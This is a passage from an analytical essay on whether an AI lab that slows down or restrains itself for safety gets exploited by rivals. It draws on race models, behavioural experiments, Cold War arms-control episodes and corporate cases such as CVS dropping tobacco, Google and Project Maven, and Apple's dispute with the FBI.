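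Luck also changes how information affects safety. Competitors compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect dominates only in highly decisive races. In other races, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy. They cite the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as a case where information made a race more dangerous, because it showed the United States that it was behind but not by much. President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project, and the first American satellite went up four months later. A lab that pauses because its model has crossed a published threshold similarly shows its rivals how capable that model is.

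*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race closer to the prisoner's dilemma that people often have in mind. Two teams develop AI over about 100 rounds. A team can work safely, at a cost, or unsafely and 1.5 times as fast. The first to finish takes a large prize, but an unsafe winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. If the chance of a setback is 50%, the payoffs per round with the paper's main parameters are as follows.

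| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Team works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team works unsafely | 76.2 | 38.5 |

A team that works safely on its own gets almost nothing, but its promise doesn't change what the rival does. The rival gains more by working unsafely whether the team works safely (76.2 against 51) or unsafely (38.5 against 0.6). Almost all of the team's loss comes directly from working safely, rather than from the rival's response. People who say that competitors would "take advantage" of a lone promise may well be describing this situation, in which the competitors would have raced anyway.

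Han and colleagues then let teams offer a pledge that takes effect only if both sides accept it, with a penalty that slows down anyone who breaks it. They simulated populations in which teams tend to copy successful strategies. The pledges made development considerably safer when the setback risk was between about 33% and 78%, the range where the dilemma arises at this speed. The penalty matters because some teams would otherwise sign the pledge just to find a careful partner and then outrun that partner.

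### When a disaster would end the race for everyone

In that model, only the unsafe team suffers from its setback. In two 2026 papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh assume instead that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so even a selfish firm has some interest in its rival's caution. These papers are probably the most direct studies so far of what happens when only one firm slows down.

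In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both have stopped. At some level of technology, the danger becomes great enough that a firm would rather stop even if its rival had already stopped. If one firm stops at that point and its rival sees this, the rival stops too. The rival doesn't exploit the first firm's decision because going on alone is no longer worth the risk.

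A firm that stops earlier loses the lead, since its rival continues. But the rival doesn't go as far as it would against a close competitor, because a firm well ahead has little market share left to win. In one of the paper's examples, two firms advancing side by side could push the technology to a level of about 4.3. If one of them stopped at the very start, the other would choose to stop at about 1.1. The firm that stopped at the start would give up most of the market, but it would also prevent most of the danger.

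All this depends on the rival noticing that the other firm has stopped. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because whoever stops first falls behind while the danger continues. The same happens if each firm thinks the other is too likely to be the kind that never stops. But faster news doesn't always help. When the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

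Stopping for good is an extreme promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down and start again. In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger grows as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of what that research can handle. When the danger is low, firms race and can't sustain a shared slowdown. When it is high, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. In between, racing and slowing down together are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

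The paper works through a leader's choice in this middle range. The leader is slightly ahead, and its technology is exactly as advanced as safety research can handle. If it races, it expects 0.3448 for each unit of its initial rate of profit. If it slows down until the rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing, it expects 0.3396, or 1.5% less. The same formulas give about 0.370 if the rival also slows down once level. With these numbers, the leader should slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will follow is better than one in six. Fudenberg and Koh chose the parameters for illustration, so the odds for real labs could be very different. Still, a slowdown that leaves the leader only slightly worse off if it fails is much less frightening than the 0.6 in the table above.

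*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the gloomier conclusion that greater shared risk fails to deter the race and widens the range of conditions in which actors deploy a technology with negative expected value to society. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one firm's restraint reduces the danger to itself. If the rival will build the dangerous system regardless, a disaster hurts the careful firm as much as the careless one, so the risk doesn't affect whether going first is better than going second. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down gains a period of safety because the rival needs time to catch up. A lab in the middle of the pack gains much less, since the labs ahead of it keep advancing.

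Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes a shared slowdown harder to sustain in the middle range, because a firm could race in secret and build a lasting lead before anyone noticed. They suggest giving outside evaluators access to models still in development. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge is dangerous because teams choose their safety levels only once and can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that can adjust as they go can use the same information to check whether a slowdown is genuine. Disclosure by a lab that pauses therefore helps most if its rivals are able and willing to respond in kind, and may do harm if they only want to know how close they are.

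### Copying the leader

Most of these models assume that each competitor advances by its own efforts, but AI labs also learn a good deal from each other. Suppose a leader advances by 1 unit a month, while its follower advances by 0.5 units on its own and also copies a tenth of the gap between them each month. The gap settles at 5 units, where both advance at the same rate. If the leader pauses for three months, the gap shrinks to about 2.4 units, and the follower slows down as it catches up because there is less to copy. Once the leader resumes, its lead gradually recovers, with about half of the lost part returning within seven months. If the follower had instead advanced by 1 unit a month without copying, the pause would have permanently reduced the gap by 3 units.

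Copying can thus make a pause less damaging to the leader than it looks, as long as the follower can't pass the leader by copying alone. But with the gap halved, the follower may decide that the race is worth trying to win after all and put much more into its own research, as Harris and Vickers would predict. Withholding a finished model carries less of this risk than halting training, because the lab keeps advancing in private and rivals have less to copy, though the lab gives up sales in the meantime.

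In these models, a rival can exploit a lab's safety promise only under fairly specific conditions. The risk is greatest when the race is close, the first to finish takes nearly everything, the rivals know how close they are, and a little less testing could decide the result. A leader's promise is easier to exploit in such a race than a laggard's, and partial caution can be worse than either full caution or none. When harm is shared, one lab's caution lets a rival that had been holding back relax, as in Hoel's model, but if the danger is great enough, even a selfish rival has a reason to stop. When rewards are spread more evenly or the gap is wide, the rival mostly gains what the careful lab has given up, and would have raced at about the same speed without the promise.

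## Experiments on one-sided restraint, and two tests from arms control

Race models can show when a rival would gain by taking advantage of a careful lab, but people don't always do what benefits them most. Some stay cautious when a rival does, even if they could win by cutting corners, and others cut corners out of fear. Experiments can measure these habits, though only in people playing for small sums. The Cold War provides two tests with higher stakes, in which the United States gave up weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree.

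### A race between strangers

In the experiment closest to the AI case, Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game was expected to last nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

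Unsafe choices also put the winner at risk of a setback that wiped out everything he or she had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced no risk of a setback.

Under these rules, a reliably cautious player is very easy to exploit. The table shows each player's expected points in a race of exactly nine rounds.

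| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | One player takes a single Unsafe step | Both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 109.2 for that player, 8.6 for the other | 61.2 each |
| 60% | 59 each | 103.0 for that player, 8.6 for the other | 27.2 each |
| 90% | 59 each | 99.4 for that player, 8.6 for the other | 6.8 each |

A player whose opponent is certain to choose Safe every time wins the race at little risk by choosing Unsafe once. When the maximum risk is only 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so they have no reason to agree to mutual restraint.

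The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round on. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, and the results supported none of them. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't. After seeing the earlier results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, and its players chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time.

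They then searched the data for other explanations and found that players tended to follow each other's moves. Among people who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the type of regression they had registered in advance, the ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The regressions also can't prove that one player's move caused the other's, because both players were reacting to everything that had happened so far.

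The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was significant in only one of the two fullest models. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers did, which is expected because Unsafe steps are faster.

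These results suggest that a rival who sees a lab being cautious is more likely to be cautious in return. But the careful lab loses half a step whenever its rival doesn't reciprocate, and falling behind may tempt it to give up its own restraint. Because players tend to copy each other, a single Unsafe move by the rival also makes the lab more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated populations of players who followed simple rules and tended to adopt whichever rule earned more. Always choosing Safe was not the most successful rule at any of the three risk levels. At the 90% risk level, the most successful rule was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move.

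Players in the experiment could see each other's past moves but could not make public promises, so playing Safe in one round did not commit anyone to playing Safe in the next. A binding promise would remove the uncertainty about a player's future moves, with effects that depend on the rival. A rival who wanted to be careful but feared being overtaken could play Safe without that fear, while one looking for an easy win would know that a single Unsafe step was enough.

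### Pacifists, small concessions and leaders who give first

Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965), in *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games*, had people compete with a simulated partner for the use of a communication channel. Either side could use electric shocks to force the other off it. The partner refused to use shocks but kept blocking the channel, so anyone who wanted it had to keep hurting someone who wouldn't retaliate. Most people kept using the shocks, and the partner's pacifism did not shame them into sharing.

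This result is discouraging for a lab that hopes to win rivals over by example alone. But the pacifist had fewer defences than a lab would. A lab that refuses to skip safety tests can still compete on price and quality, and it can drop its restraint if a rival takes advantage of that restraint.

The psychologist Charles Osgood built that kind of protection into a plan for easing the nuclear arms race, published in 1962. One side would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the other side to reciprocate. It would keep enough weapons to defend itself and make bigger concessions only if the other side returned the small ones. Svenn Lindskold, another psychologist, reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1978 and found that it broadly supported the plan. In many of the experiments, people played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a programmed partner, and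 they cooperated more when the partner announced cooperative moves and then made them. Anyone who exploited Osgood's negotiator would lose the next concession, whereas the pacifist's opponents lost nothing.

In other experiments, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to pay into a common fund. Each unit paid in returns less than one unit to the person who paid it, but more than one unit to the group as a whole. In some groups everyone pays at the same time, while in others a leader pays first and the rest see the amount. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled data from 14 such studies, covering 369 groups. Groups with a leader contributed more, and the difference lasted across rounds. Since the experimenters chose the leaders at random, the increase can't be due to unusually generous people volunteering for the role.

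*Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023) reports that followers contribute, on average, about 79% of what the leader does. Suppose four people have 10 each, and every unit put in a shared fund pays 0.4 to each of them. If the leader gives 10 and each follower gives 7.9, the leader ends up with about 13.5 and each follower with about 15.6. If nobody had given anything, each would have kept 10. The leader therefore gains from going first as long as the followers give more than 5 each on average. In practice the gain is smaller because groups without a leader also contribute something, and in some studies leaders may have earned less than people in those groups.

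In this example, the followers are better off than the leader, but they haven't exploited the leader if the leader's gift made them give more than they otherwise would have. The leader's shortfall is then a cost of leading. It still discourages people from leading, and Eichenseer finds that only a small proportion of group members are willing to lead.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin explain the leader's influence with a model in which some people will contribute if they don't expect too many others to free-ride. Once the leader has visibly contributed, followers have one fewer potential free rider to worry about. In a group of N people, this multiplies the share of free riders that a willing follower will tolerate by (N − 1)/(N − 2). The share rises by half in a group of four, but by only an eighth in a group of ten. The model therefore implies that an example should influence each follower most in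 a small field, such as the few labs that train the most capable models. The data only partly fit the model. Followers did match their leaders less closely in larger groups, but total contributions still rose with group size, perhaps because a leader with more followers has more to gain by going first.

A leader can also set a bad example, since followers give less when the leader gives little. These games also have no prize for finishing first. A follower who keeps his money benefits from the leader's contribution but doesn't overtake him, so the results apply better to labs that share a danger than to labs competing for the same contract.

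### Biological weapons, 1969

Both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s (Tucker and Mahan, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, 2009). In November 1969, President Nixon renounced the American ones, limited future research to defence and asked the Pentagon for plans to dispose of the stockpile. He apparently did not discuss this with Moscow first.

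The United States gave up little. According to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), the National Security Council thought that biological weapons had little value for retaliation. The country had a limited supply of them, had a large nuclear arsenal, and kept its chemical weapons. Nixon was also under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, so the announcement brought him some political relief.

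Moscow responded well in public. It had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, and it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. But Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, finds that at some point between 1969 and 1971 the Soviet government secretly decided to build a very large new program that would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons than natural strains. The program became by far the largest in the world and ran in violation of the treaty until the Soviet Union collapsed.

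The timing is consistent with Soviet leaders having seen an abandoned field and taken advantage of it, but does not prove that they did. The older Soviet program had made little progress in the late 1960s, and one of its scientists later claimed that the military had considered shutting it down.

But much of what Zilinskas describes points to other motives. In August 1967, more than two years before Nixon's announcement, a secret decree had called for Soviet preparations to match what Moscow believed was a successful American program in chemical and biological warfare. After the announcement, the KGB kept telling scientists in secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing such weapons. When the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons facilities in 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known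 the American program was over but may not have told the people making decisions. The United States may also have made its own announcement less credible, since its intelligence services reportedly used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret program.

Scientific ambition also played a part. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that the Communist Party leadership would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The general who ran the existing program became his ally. At the time, the military thought it was behind the United States and had just fought border clashes with China.

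Soviet leaders exploited Nixon's renunciation only if they expanded their program because the Americans had left the field. If they didn't believe that the Americans had left, or if Ovchinnikov would have got his laboratories anyway, the renunciation simply failed to stop them. The Soviet documents that could settle this are still secret. Given the 1967 decree and the KGB's briefings, disbelief and ambition seem to explain the expansion better than opportunism does, although the KGB might have told scientists that the Americans were still in the field just to motivate them. Either way, the Soviet Union was able to commit publicly to following the American example while secretly ignoring it.

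### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He promised to do this whatever Moscow did, but invited it to take similar steps. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls this approach "unilateral-reciprocal". Bush also took the country's strategic bombers off alert. By the end of the next day, none were on alert for the first time in over 30 years, according to Koch's 2012 study of the same name.

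Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He promised to eliminate Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, remove tactical weapons from surface ships and multipurpose submarines, and take 503 long-range missiles off alert. Bush and Gorbachev's successor, Boris Yeltsin, each announced further cuts the following January. Russia never adopted everything Bush had suggested, but the American nuclear stockpile alone shrank by half between 1990 and 1994.

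The clearest difference from 1969 is that in 1991 Moscow wanted much the same thing as Washington. A failed coup that August had raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, stress Soviet fears of losing control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Cuts would also save money, about 11 billion roubles by one Soviet official's estimate. Bush's announcement made it easier for Gorbachev to make cuts that already suited him. In 1969, nobody with power in Moscow seems to have had a strong reason to give up biological weapons.

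Verification explains less than one might expect. Neither Nixon nor Bush arranged for inspectors to check what the other side did, and the treaty that followed Nixon's decision had no inspection system. Nixon's government publicised the destruction of its own stockpile and let Soviet officials visit, but this did not reveal what the Soviets were doing. Cheating was also easier with germs than with many of the weapons Bush's proposals covered, because a government can hide a weapons laboratory inside a vaccine institute, while bombers on runways are visible. Stored warheads are harder to count than bombers, and the two countries have never made the cuts to tactical weapons legally binding.

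Some of Bush's steps were easy to undo, as Osgood advised. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* points out that the navy would stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons only in "normal circumstances", which left the United States free to redeploy them in a crisis. But the whole package was much bigger than the small opening concession in Osgood's plan. Bidgood and Revill, drawing on the same case, recommend that a country that wants others to follow take steps that are costly and hard to reverse.

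They also describe an easily reversible step that failed. In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to join him. He kept this up for about 19 months, while the Americans carried out more than 20 tests. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had already "finished their tests", so a joint halt would leave the Americans unable to catch up. His officials also remembered that Khrushchev had begun a similar moratorium in 1958 and abruptly ended it three years later. Gorbachev told Reagan about the 1985 moratorium only a day before announcing it to the world, which made it look like propaganda. In 1991, Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. By then, both countries had also largely finished building their latest generation of nuclear weapons.

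Reagan didn't exploit the moratorium in the sense used here. The Americans were modernising their arsenal and would almost certainly have tested anyway, so the Soviets lost only the benefit of their own tests. A lab could meet the same suspicion if it announced a pause just after finishing a large training run. Rivals still in the middle of theirs would think it was asking everyone to stop when that suited it best.

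### Applying this to firms

Players in the race experiment spent about 20 minutes on it, could earn a bonus of at most £5, and never learned who their opponents were. Rival labs know each other well and will compete for years, which gives them more chances to reward caution and punish cheating. Their managers also answer to investors, and the prize is vastly larger. So the experiments are better evidence that people are inclined to reciprocate than of how much money they would give up to do so. The experiments also did not test targeted pressure from a government.

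The stakes in the Cold War cases were enormous, but there are very few cases, and each has several plausible explanations. States can also hide things that firms can't. Soviet scientists couldn't leave for an American laboratory, while AI researchers often change employers and take what they know with them. A lab that secretly broke a shared slowdown would have trouble keeping its staff quiet for long, though a short period of secrecy might be enough if labs are only months apart. AI development also hasn't levelled off, and Bidgood and Revill suggest that one-sided steps may have better prospects where weapons development has.

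Nixon could also give up biological weapons without relying on the Soviet Union to do the same. When the Soviets built up theirs, the United States still had its nuclear arsenal, and its survival wasn't at risk. A lab that refuses one use of its models but keeps selling them for other uses is in a similar position, provided that the customer it turned away doesn't retaliate. A lab that stops training its next model, however, gives up progress on its main product. The superpowers set no precedent for that, since neither ever gave up its main weapon alone to see whether the other would follow.

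## Other industries: what rivals and governments did when companies restrained themselves

Companies have voluntarily given up products and customers far more often than states have given up weapons, usually when competitors wanted the business. Their record is more relevant to AI labs than arms control is, but it is biased because people mostly write about a company's restraint when it collapses or causes a fight. KFF Health News mentions that the retailer Target stopped selling cigarettes in 1996, a decision few people discuss now, presumably because so little came of it. The famous cases below therefore probably overstate how often restraint ends in trouble. They are better evidence of how rivals and governments behave once trouble starts.

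### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association began requiring its members to join a program called Responsible Care. Members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing their waste, but each firm decided by how much and assessed its own progress. One association board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a firm for falling short.

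Well over 100 firms made the Responsible Care promise together, so it wasn't unilateral. But it still tests whether companies keep their promises when nobody can punish them for failing to, and every unilateral promise depends on that.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with the rest of the industry using a federal database in which factories report their toxic emissions. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

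Members of the program improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler regressions they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Poor performers have the most to gain from a badge that makes all firms look alike, and the program had attracted firms that were dirtier than others in their line of business.

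The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so better performance was possible. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have shifted outside pressure onto firms that hadn't joined. They also raise the possibility that members reported their emissions more carefully and so looked worse at the start than they were.

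Members that signed up and did little got the same reputation as members that spent heavily on cleaner plants, for less money. If they made less effort because membership shielded them from criticism, they were exploiting the others. The slower improvement in the simpler regressions is weak evidence of this. Whether or not members exploited each other, the program failed to make them clean up faster. The association later tightened it. According to the Duke Chronicle (2002), the industry responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security program with outside verification.

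American nuclear operators did much better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits INPO with a surprising improvement in safety. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any one plant would hurt them all.

Chemical firms shared a reputation, as nuclear plant operators did, but the nuclear industry's INPO could put pressure on laggards. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual closed session where chief executives see themselves ranked from best to worst. If embarrassment wasn't enough, INPO could go to the federal regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that the regulator ordered a shutdown in one of those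 cases.

The operators also had less to fear from each other because regulation limited competition between them. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs had to pay for replacement power, but it didn't usually lose customers to neighboring utilities. Most of the loss was therefore the expense of the shutdown itself, which left rivals little to exploit.

Like nuclear operators, AI labs can be harmed by each other's accidents, but they don't have the operators' protected markets. Their safety frameworks also look more like Responsible Care than INPO, since each lab sets its own thresholds and largely judges its own compliance. Labs would find it hard to build an equivalent of INPO by themselves. King and Lenox point out that antitrust rules often restrict how far competitors may penalise each other for breaking a collective agreement, and they think INPO worked partly because a regulator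 backed it.

### CVS stops selling cigarettes

The pharmacy chain CVS acted alone in 2014 when it announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 stores. According to Chain Store Age, it expected to lose about $2 billion a year in revenue, $1.5 billion from tobacco and the rest from other things smokers bought on the same trip. That was about 1.5% of the more than $137 billion in total sales CVS expected that year.

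No big rival followed when CVS stopped selling tobacco in September 2014. Walgreens argued that pharmacies made only 4% of US tobacco sales, so a ban in pharmacies would hardly reduce smoking (CBS News, *CVS ends tobacco sales, but rivals aren't following*). AI labs make the same marginal risk argument about models similar to ones already on sale. Five years later, *Why Can't Drugstores Quit Cigarettes?* (Wahba, 2019) found that Walgreens and Rite Aid still sold cigarettes because they badly needed the customers that cigarettes brought in. In 2026, Walgreens stores were half of the pharmacies selling tobacco in California, and Walgreens' new owner had decided to bring back e-cigarettes, which the chain had dropped in 2019 (American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, 2026).

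If every smoker goes to the next shop, Walgreens could be right that one chain's exit changes nothing. Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy’s Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, tested this with data from households that scan everything they buy. They counted a household as having stopped buying cigarettes if it bought none for six months during the year after CVS's exit.

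| Where the household had bought cigarettes | Households | Share that stopped | Likelihood of stopping, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 31% | 1.38 |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 11% | 0.82 |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 19% | 1 (baseline) |

The adjustment matters because people who bought only at CVS were already lighter smokers. After it, they were 38% more likely to stop than people who had never bought there, with a margin of error from 6% to 81%. Customers who had also bought elsewhere were no more likely to stop than anyone else.

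Polinski and colleagues also compared 13 states where CVS had a large market share with three where it had no stores. Purchases didn't drop immediately, but in each of the following eight months they fell by a further 0.14 packs per smoker relative to the comparison states. The total reduction was about five packs per smoker, or 95 million packs, roughly 1% of cigarette sales in those 13 states.

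CVS employed all of the researchers and paid for the study. The 1% fall also looks large given that pharmacies of every brand made only 4% of national sales, although CVS was unusually strong in those states. CVS ran a prominent campaign against smoking at the same time, which may account for some of the fall. A fall is still plausible, because Phillips et al. note that people who don't smoke every day have few cravings between cigarettes, so what they see in a shop is more likely to prompt an impulse purchase. These customers would make fewer such purchases if they no longer saw cigarettes behind the till.

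CVS's loss came almost entirely from the sales it gave up when it stopped selling tobacco. Smokers moved to shops that already sold cigarettes, and there is little sign that those shops did anything differently because CVS had left. KFF Health News reports that CVS's sales outside the pharmacy fell for a few quarters. By 2019 they were growing by 0.5%, while those of Walgreens and Rite Aid had shrunk for four quarters in a row, according to Wahba. Many things affect a chain's sales, so these figures don't show that quitting tobacco paid off, but they make it hard to argue that it crippled the company.

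CVS then used its restraint against its rivals. It also managed drug benefits for employers and insurers, and Fox Business' *CVS Health stretches anti-tobacco push to new prescription drug network* reports that it planned a network in which patients would pay extra to fill prescriptions at stores that sold tobacco. The charge could reach $15, according to HuffPost's *CVS To Charge Some Customers More For Using Pharmacies That Sell Cigarettes*. CBS News reported that about two dozen state legal officials were also pressing the other chains, which had made no such promise, to stop selling tobacco. Officials can thus help a company whose restraint they like, though this probably depends on the restraint being popular and on nobody in government needing the product.

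### Google leaves Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. Executives played down the contract as a $9 million deal, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel it. Fortune (2018) reported that on 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff there would be "no follow-on to Maven" once the contract expired the following March. Google then published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

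The Pentagon soon found other suppliers. Microsoft began related work in 2019 for about $30 million, and Amazon in 2020 for about $20 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. The Next Web (2019) cited a report that Palantir, a data analysis company with close military ties, was also building AI to analyse drone video.

Most of Google's loss came from giving up the work itself rather than from rivals exploiting its decision. Amazon and Microsoft already dominated government cloud services, so they were the obvious candidates to take over the work and needn't have changed their plans. The two contracts were also worth far less than the $250 million a year that Google had hoped for, though the program may have spent much more on other suppliers. Palantir's case comes closer to exploitation. Its co-founder Peter Thiel called Google's choice to drop Maven while exploring a search engine for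 China "seemingly treasonous", and said the CIA should investigate. If Thiel hoped to help Palantir, he was using Google's refusal to encourage the government to put pressure on a competitor.

The government didn't take up the invitation. Internal documents obtained by the Center for Public Integrity show that the rejection shook the Defense Department, which was looking for ways to win over Silicon Valley. The department had good reasons to be polite, because it wanted the whole industry's help and Google earned so little from the military that losing defence contracts would hardly have hurt the company. Google had also refused less than its critics supposed. It never renounced defence work in general, and The Intercept (2019) reported that an executive told staff the company's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor for Maven.

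The withdrawal did not keep AI out of drone surveillance, because the work went ahead elsewhere, but it did keep Google's own AI out for a time. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the company removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, a few weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. Google's *Responsible AI*, a post published with the new principles, cites global competition for AI leadership and argues that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together.

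No public evidence shows that an official threatened Google over the pledge, so targeted pressure remains a guess. Competition explains the change about as well. Rivals had been doing the work for years, and Google's refusal no longer prevented much. By the spring of 2026, Google had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that Google could argue that refusing them carried serious legal and business risks. By then the Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for refusing.

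Google conceded more in its new contract than dropping its old pledge required. The contract states that the technology isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that interfere with lawful uses. A company that gives up a refusal may therefore end up with less control than it would have asked for if it had never refused, because it negotiates after its competitors have set the terms.

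### Restraint that heads off a law

Governments can also reward restraint by leaving an industry alone. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model firms that cut pollution voluntarily to deter campaigns for a law. The argument depends on campaigning being expensive. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the people living near some factories, and getting it passed would cost them 6. They would campaign, for a net gain of 4. If the factories first make voluntary cuts worth 5 to the residents, the law would add only another 5, less than the cost of getting it passed. The residents then don't campaign and gain 5 instead of 4, while the factories avoid half of the clean-up the law would have required.

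Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in American data on toxic releases. Firms cut their releases more where membership of conservation groups had grown, and the researchers took that growth as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. This fits the history of Responsible Care, in which firms across the industry improved whether or not they had joined. Michael Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, the Duke Chronicle reported.

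A firm that acts alone gains much less from this. Suppose five equal factories cause the pollution and only one cleans up. Even if it stops polluting completely, it provides only 2 of the 10, and a law would still add 8 for a cost of 6, so the residents campaign anyway. The careful factory has paid early for a cleanup that the law would soon have required of everyone, although it will at least find the law cheap to obey while its rivals rush to comply.

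For an AI lab whose aim is safety, it may be better if voluntary measures fail to prevent a law. In the first version of the example, the factories removed half the pollution, while the law would have removed all of it. If voluntary frameworks persuade legislators that AI labs are already managing the risks, the labs avoid regulation but leave the public less protected. So far, though, some lawmakers have written laws that build on the frameworks, which places part of the burden on labs that had promised less.

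### Apple refuses the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work phone, an iPhone issued by the county, but it was locked with a passcode, and too many wrong guesses might have erased its contents. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off this protection and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions.

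Apple had tried to make such demands pointless. According to prosecutors, it had helped the government get into at least 70 phones since 2008. In 2014 it redesigned its software so that it could no longer bypass a passcode, and said so publicly. This was a foreclosure guarantee of the kind Patell and Guest recommend, since Apple had removed the ability as well as promising not to use it. But the guarantee was incomplete because iPhones accept new system software if Apple has signed it, so the FBI asked for an altered version. Apple estimated that six to ten employees could write it in two to four weeks.

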